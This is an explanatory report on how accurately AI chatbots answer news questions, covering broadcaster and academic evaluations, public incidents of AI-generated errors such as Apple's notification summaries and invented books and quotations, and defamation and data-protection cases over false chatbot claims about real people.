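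The graders also had an interest in the result. They were judging how well AI companies' products used their employers' work, and CBC/Radio-Canada was among the Canadian media groups suing OpenAI over copyright. DW, the German international broadcaster, reports that when the study came out, the EBU's members were pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity, and the EBU had joined "Facts In: Facts Out", a campaign aimed at AI companies. Hiding the assistants' names kept graders from favouring one company, but they could still have graded all four strictly.

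Some of the criticisms are strict. ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", where the source suggested that he lacked "preparation". The Spanish broadcaster RTVE called the difference "a very relevant nuance", but an ordinary reader might not care. The study does not report how often two journalists would have given the same answer the same grade, so we can't tell how much the results depend on who did the grading.

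Other features of the study probably made the assistants look better than they are. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies' software from reading their websites, but they lifted the blocks for the test. The organisers did not choose questions to trip the assistants up, and they fixed the list well in advance, so few of the stories were still breaking. Each broadcaster's project team also checked every significant problem that its journalists reported, which would remove false alarms but not catch errors the journalists had missed.

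The study most lacks a human comparison. Nobody graded news articles, or journalists' own short answers to the same questions, by the same rules. Public broadcasters would surely do better than 20 percent on accuracy, but they might do worse on context than they expect.

In an earlier, smaller study, BBC journalists found significant problems in 51 percent of 362 answers from December 2024. In the new round, the share was 37 percent of the BBC's 237 answers. A fall that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but with samples of this size, the fall in significant accuracy problems from 31 to 25 percent could be. The two rounds also used different questions and, for three of the assistants, different versions of the product.

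### Tests of newer assistants

The EBU was still using the 2025 figures in July 2026, when it called for rules to hold AI companies accountable (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). The closest study to a repeat is *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere. For two weeks in February 2026, the researchers asked six models with web search 2,100 questions, each with five possible answers, about stories that the BBC had published in six languages, usually within the previous 24 hours.

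Google's Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate at 95.6 percent, just ahead of Grok 4 at 95.0. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet also scored above 90 percent, while GPT-5 scored 85.0 and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0. Without web search, accuracy dropped to between 51 and 61 percent, still well above the 20 percent expected from guessing.

These scores are much better than those in the broadcasters' study, but the task was easier. A model only had to pick the right date or place from a list, and could not lose marks for a missing link or a misleading summary. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options from one day's questions, the best systems' scores fell by 11 to 13 percent, which would leave them at about 80 percent or slightly higher. Gemini 3 Flash had written the questions, so its narrow lead over Grok 4 is weak evidence that it is the better model.

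Accuracy differed widely between languages, at 79 percent in Hindi and between 89 and 91 percent in the other five. The models wrote fluent Hindi, but when answering Hindi questions they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The English sources often gave different details from the BBC's Hindi story. Most errors in every language came from retrieval failures, which were more common in Hindi. As with GPT-4's weaker exam results in Telugu, the errors repeatedly affect the same group of people, but here the immediate cause is what the search returns.

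The models also did much worse when a question contained a small mistake, such as the wrong day for a resignation. Models that scored 88 to 96 percent on correct questions scored 19 to 70 percent on altered ones. The most easily misled model answered as if the false detail were true 64 percent of the time. People often misremember the news, so this weakness probably matters more in daily use than the high scores suggest.

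A test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, seems to contradict this. They put 30 questions based on propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question was why Ukraine had bombed the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, an ancient monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot identified the false premise. According to Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse.

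The two results are compatible if the models depend on what others have published. Journalists had already written about who shelled the monastery, so a search would find the correction. But when a question gives the wrong day for a mayor's resignation, no published article corrects it, so the chatbot has to find the error by comparing the question with the original report.

Chatbots also still give outdated answers. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the main false claims about sensitive civic topics. But some chatbots gave old figures or policies as current, and several presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Asking the questions daily also revealed changes in the answers that a single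 test would miss.

Future scores will depend heavily on the grading rules. For *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) had experienced journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals write standards for news answers, then adjusted AI graders to apply them to about 3,000 prompts. Unlike the broadcasters, they measured how well the human experts agreed with one another, and found high agreement on classifying sources. *NewsBench* leaves answers without any citations out of its source-quality score, whereas the broadcasters counted a lack of citations as a significant problem. Hundreds of Gemini's answers from 2025 would therefore have failed the broadcasters' test but been left out of the *NewsBench* score. *NewsBench* also marks a claim as false only if the evidence clearly contradicts it, so unsupported claims that nobody can refute pass as true.

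### Errors that reached the public under an editor's name

In the tests, trained journalists were looking for mistakes. Three cases from outside the tests show what happens when an error goes through a normal publishing process.

In December 2024, Apple's software condensed several BBC notifications into one line and displayed it beside the BBC's logo on some users' iPhones. The line included the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself, which the BBC had never reported. A summary of *New York Times* alerts stated that Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, had been arrested, when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant. In January, another summary of BBC notifications named Luke Littler as world darts champion before he had played the final.

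The Netanyahu alert is a logic error, because an arrest does not follow from a warrant. No editorial check could have caught any of these errors, because Apple's software rewrote the alerts on each user's phone after the BBC's editors had approved them. The BBC complained in December. Apple first promised to label the summaries more clearly, then suspended them for news apps in mid-January. It brought them back later in 2025 as an opt-in feature, with a warning that a summary might change a headline's meaning.

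In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list of 15 books, ten of which did not exist. The list credited real authors with invented books that had plausible plots, such as *Tidewater Dreams* by Isabel Allende and *The Last Algorithm* by Andy Weir. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* ran the same list. Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, had used AI to compile it for King Features, a company that sells ready-made supplements to newspapers. He admitted that he had not checked the result.

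King Features relied on its writer, Buscaglia, to check the list, and the newspapers relied on King Features. A search for any of the ten titles would have exposed the problem in seconds. The *Sun-Times* newsroom had neither written nor approved the supplement, but readers had no reason to know that, because it came with their Sunday paper. The *Sun-Times* removed the supplement from its digital edition and did not charge subscribers for it, and King Features stopped working with Buscaglia.

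A year later the same thing happened in a book that did have a fact-checker. *The Future of Truth*, by the filmmaker Steven Rosenbaum, is about how AI affects people's understanding of truth. It came out on 12 May 2026. Five days later *The New York Times* asked Rosenbaum about several quotations that seemed to be false, and the next evening he confirmed that they came from AI tools. He had used ChatGPT and Claude for research and editing, marked in his notes which information came from AI, and sent those claims to a fact-checker associated with the publisher.

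The technology journalist Kara Swisher did not recognise the quotation attributed to her as anything she would say, and the neuroscientist Lisa Feldman Barrett said hers misrepresented her views. A remark by the data journalist Meredith Broussard was real but came from a radio interview, not from the book that Rosenbaum cited. The philosopher Lee McIntyre found extra words in his quotation, though they did not distort his meaning.

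Kyle Orland, a journalist at *Ars Technica*, suggested that such errors get through because fact-checkers are used to assuming that an author has copied a direct quotation word for word, so they concentrate on whether the surrounding claims are true. That assumption fails when a language model produces the quotation, because the model predicts what a person might have said. The only reliable check is to find the sentence in the original, which is feasible in practice. Editors at *Wired*, which published an extract two days after the book's release, stated that they had verified every quotation in it. Rosenbaum took responsibility for the errors and promised to correct future editions, but copies already sold still contain them.

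The three cases needed different safeguards. King Features or the newspapers could have looked up the books, and a stricter fact-checker could have traced Rosenbaum's quotations. The BBC could only complain about Apple's alerts. It also had the most to lose from another company's mistake, since 42 percent of British adults in BBC research said an error in an AI summary would make them trust the original news source less.

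### False claims about real people

People whom chatbots falsely accuse of crimes have brought claims under defamation law and European data protection law. Defamation law protects a person's reputation against false statements made to others, while European data protection law requires companies to keep personal data accurate, whether or not anyone else has seen it.

The first American defamation case over AI output to reach a judgment was *Walters v. OpenAI*. In May 2023 Fred Riehl, who edited a website about guns, gave ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit brought by a gun rights group and asked for a summary. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link. When Riehl tried again, it generated a summary that accused Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, of embezzling money from the group. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Riehl soon found that the accusation was false and never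 published it.

A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. It found that a reader in Riehl's position could not reasonably have taken the summary as fact, because ChatGPT had warned him that it could not read the document and OpenAI warned all users that ChatGPT's answers might be wrong. The court also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless, or that it was at fault under the stricter standard for public figures. It found that he had suffered no loss, since the one person who saw the claim did not believe it.

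OpenAI would have won on any one of these grounds, so the case does not settle whether a warning is enough by itself. Other courts also need not follow the decision, which came from a single state trial court. OpenAI would have had a much harder case if a reader had believed the accusation and cancelled Walters's radio programme.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 over a claim in an AI Overview, the summary at the top of Google's search results. The claim was that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies, but not Wolf River. According to the company, the pages that Google linked to did not support the claim, and customers cancelled contracts after reading it. Google replied that mistakes can happen with new technology and that it had corrected this one quickly.

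Google moved the case to a federal court, which sent it back to the state court in 2025 without deciding whether the statement was defamatory. That left open whether customers cancelled because of the AI Overview, which Wolf River has to prove, and whether Google can use the American law that protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. That protection seems a poor fit because Google's software wrote the sentence about Wolf River itself and no other website had published it, but *Walters* did not decide whether it applies.

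The Norwegian case involves a worse accusation but no known harm to the man's reputation. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison, though he has never been accused of any crime. The answer also included correct details, such as his home town and the number and sex of his children, so somebody who knew him slightly might have believed it. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority. The group asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the false material and change its model.

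European law requires personal data to be accurate and lets people have errors corrected. When noyb filed its complaint, regulators had not resolved how these rules apply to information inside a language model. By then, OpenAI had connected ChatGPT to web search, and it no longer gave the false answer about Holmen, but noyb argued that the falsehood might remain inside the model. That is difficult to establish because a model does not store a sentence about Holmen that anyone could look up.

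In all three disputes, the companies could point to notices that AI answers may contain mistakes. This defence has some force, because chatbots are useful even though they err, and a company that had to pay for every false sentence might stop its chatbot from answering questions about people. A clear warning also gives users a reason to check an answer before they act on it, as Riehl did.

But the same warning appears under correct and incorrect answers, so it doesn't help anyone tell them apart. Checking an answer properly also takes far longer than most people would spend. Journalists in the broadcasters' study reported that a single answer could take several hours. People and companies that an answer accuses are in a weaker position still, because the warning addresses the user. Holmen, for example, could not check what ChatGPT told his neighbours, nor could Wolf River make its customers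 read the warning.

Developers can block false statements about a particular person, but only crudely. In 2023, ChatGPT falsely said that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery, when he had actually reported the crime. By late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-reply whenever it was about to produce his name. Such a filter also blocks accurate answers about Hood, including that he was the whistleblower, and answers about anyone else with the same name.
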